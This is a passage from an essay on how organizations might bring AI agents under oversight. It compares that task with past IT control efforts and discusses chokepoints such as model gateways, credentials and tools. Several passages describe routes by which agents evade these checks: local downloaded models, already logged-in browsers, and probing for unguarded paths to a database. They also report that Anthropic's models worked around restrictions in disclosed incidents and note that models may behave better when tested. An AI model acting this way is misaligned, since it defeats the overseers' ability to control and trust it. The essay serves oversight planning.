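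The 2021 order had a similar result. It required agencies to use multifactor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) by November of that year. House committee members complained at a hearing that only 13 of dozens of agencies had fully deployed it about six months after the deadline, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that when projects are hard to compare directly, we can compare how far each one missed its plan. By that measure the two classes look more alike, since most agencies were late with logging and many were late with multifactor login. Whichever class AI agents belong to, organizations will probably take longer than planned to bring them under control.

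### Where AI agents could be stopped

AI agents have three possible chokepoints, because they must call a model, hold credentials and use tools.

The model is the strongest of these when a supplier hosts it. The AI agent can't continue without the model and sends it a request at each step of a task. If a company routes those requests through its own gateway, it can record them all and can stop the agent at the next step by canceling its key. Few older systems had anything comparable. A server, for example, keeps running when its management agent fails.

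Models with downloadable weights weaken this chokepoint. Anyone with a suitable computer can run one without a supplier, so there is no key to cancel and no bill to check. These models are also good enough for real work. In the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues, a small one did nearly as well as the main model.

Credentials work well as a chokepoint if each AI agent has its own, but badly if it borrows an employee's login.

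BCG recommends blocking an unregistered AI agent when it tries to call a company system, rather than relying on paperwork beforehand, because some builders will always ignore the official route. This works for systems behind a gateway, but an agent that can operate a web browser or write its own code may be able to bypass the gateway.

Using all three checks helps less than their individual catch rates suggest, because some agents can evade all three. If each check caught 80% of unregistered AI agents and their misses were independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of those agents would get past all three. But an agent evades every check if an employee runs it on a laptop with a downloaded model and lets it use a browser that is already logged in. If a tenth of the unregistered agents run this way, at least 10% will get through.

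It therefore makes more sense to sort a company's AI agents by where they run than to put them all in one class. An agent on a cloud platform is much like a cloud server, because the platform creates it and can list it. An agent on an employee's laptop is more like the PCs that departments bought for themselves before companies managed them centrally. An agent inside a payroll supplier's software is like a member of the supplier's staff, and the company mainly controls which data it receives. If half of the AI agents in the IT director's company belonged to the class with the 80% average and half to the class with the 40% average, the forecast would be 70.5%.

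A company can also move AI agents into the easier group. BCG advises building "golden paths", which are templates with an identity, registration and monitoring built in, and says they cut setup from weeks to a day. BCG sells this kind of work, so it may overstate the time saved, but the idea is sound. Employees accepted login directories because having an account was the easiest way to start working, and developers may accept registration for the same reason.

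### How AI agents differ from servers

Some of the differences make AI agents easier to oversee. They leave records that a person or another AI can read, often including the instructions they received. They work in steps, so a control plane can interrupt them between steps. A company can also run an AI agent through thousands of practice tasks before giving it real ones, which nobody could do with a whole corporate network.

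AI agents are harder to oversee than servers with fixed configurations, partly because they are much less predictable. The same agent can respond to the same request in different ways. If an agent does something prohibited once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A company that uses the agent 10,000 times a month should expect ten cases in that time.

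AI agents can also multiply faster than people can update an inventory by hand. In the 1990s, a new server needed a purchase order, a delivery and someone to plug it in, and the IRS still lost track of thousands of computers. A program can start hundreds of AI agents in a minute, so automatic registration is much more important for agents than it was for servers.

The most worrying difference for buyers is that an AI agent can look for a way around a restriction, as Anthropic's models did in most of the incidents it disclosed in October. Suppose there are ten ways to reach a customer database and the control plane guards nine. A program that picks one at random gets through 10% of the time, while an AI agent that keeps trying until something works gets through every time. Because routers don't search for gaps, 90% coverage was worth far more for them than it is for AI agents.

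In this respect AI agents resemble intruders more than servers, so the SIEM record is the closer match. The comparison has limits, because an intruder wants to do harm, while most AI agents are trying to finish an assigned task and many will stop at a clear refusal.

Unlike a server, an AI model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. If an agent behaves better during tests, good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in daily work, and the company has to rely more on records from real use.

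### Failures left more evidence than successes

Much of the criticism of frameworks comes from people with an incentive to criticize them, such as a rival vendor's marketing chief and analysts who advise unhappy customers. Trade magazines also had no news to report about a framework that quietly distributed software for ten years. If 60 of 100 projects worked, and reporters covered 5% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they would write about three successes and eight failures. A reader would conclude from this coverage that 73% of projects had failed, when only 40% had.

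The bias can also run the other way, because vendors publish success stories and companies prefer not to discuss the millions they wasted. Nobody can calculate which effect is larger. Auditors look for faults, but they also record good results. The IRS's improvement from 60% to 95% with Tivoli appears in an audit that criticized the program on several other points, and newspapers would probably never have reported it.

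Login directories and phone management have a better record, but choosing them because they worked biases the comparison toward success. A fair comparison class would include every system that somebody intended as a chokepoint, including the unused login cards and products that failed so completely that nobody remembers them.

Another reason for caution is that the agencies reported their own coverage. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA would start counting the computers that ran endpoint detection in fiscal 2025, so the agencies' manual reports could be checked. The 16 agencies with at least 80% coverage had reported their figures two years earlier.

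Together, these biases suggest that the frameworks did somewhat better than their reputation and the chokepoints somewhat worse. The true averages are probably closer together than the 40% and 80% in the IT director's example, but nobody has the data to say how much closer.

### Slow organizations and fast-moving AI

These comparisons all depend on the past being a reasonable guide to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give one reason to think it is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to work on removing them.

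In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. If they are right, the record of older IT systems should carry over fairly well, because it is mostly a record of how organizations behave.

The strongest evidence for caution is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

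Todd's explanation for his own misses points to a weakness in reference-class forecasting. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is close to what Kahneman and Tversky recommended, but the forecasts were wrong because the faster trend continued. Kahneman and Tversky had acknowledged that their method would rarely predict an exceptional outcome. They argued that a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptions will also predict many that don't happen.

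But Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet, which fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues. The forecasters' big errors were about what AI could do, and an organization's ability to oversee AI also depends on other things, such as who has authority over which system.

Companies have been quick to buy AI, however, which is much easier than agreeing on who may switch it off. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that by July, so customers evidently found AI easier to buy than the forecasters had assumed.

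If companies keep adding AI agents quickly but connect them to oversight slowly, coverage can fall even while the oversight team does good work. For example, if a company oversees 600 of its 1,000 agents, and the total doubles every year while the number overseen grows by 50%, then after two years it oversees 1,350 of 4,000, and coverage has fallen from 60% to 34%. Coverage would not fall this way on a platform that registers each agent as it is created, however fast the number grew.
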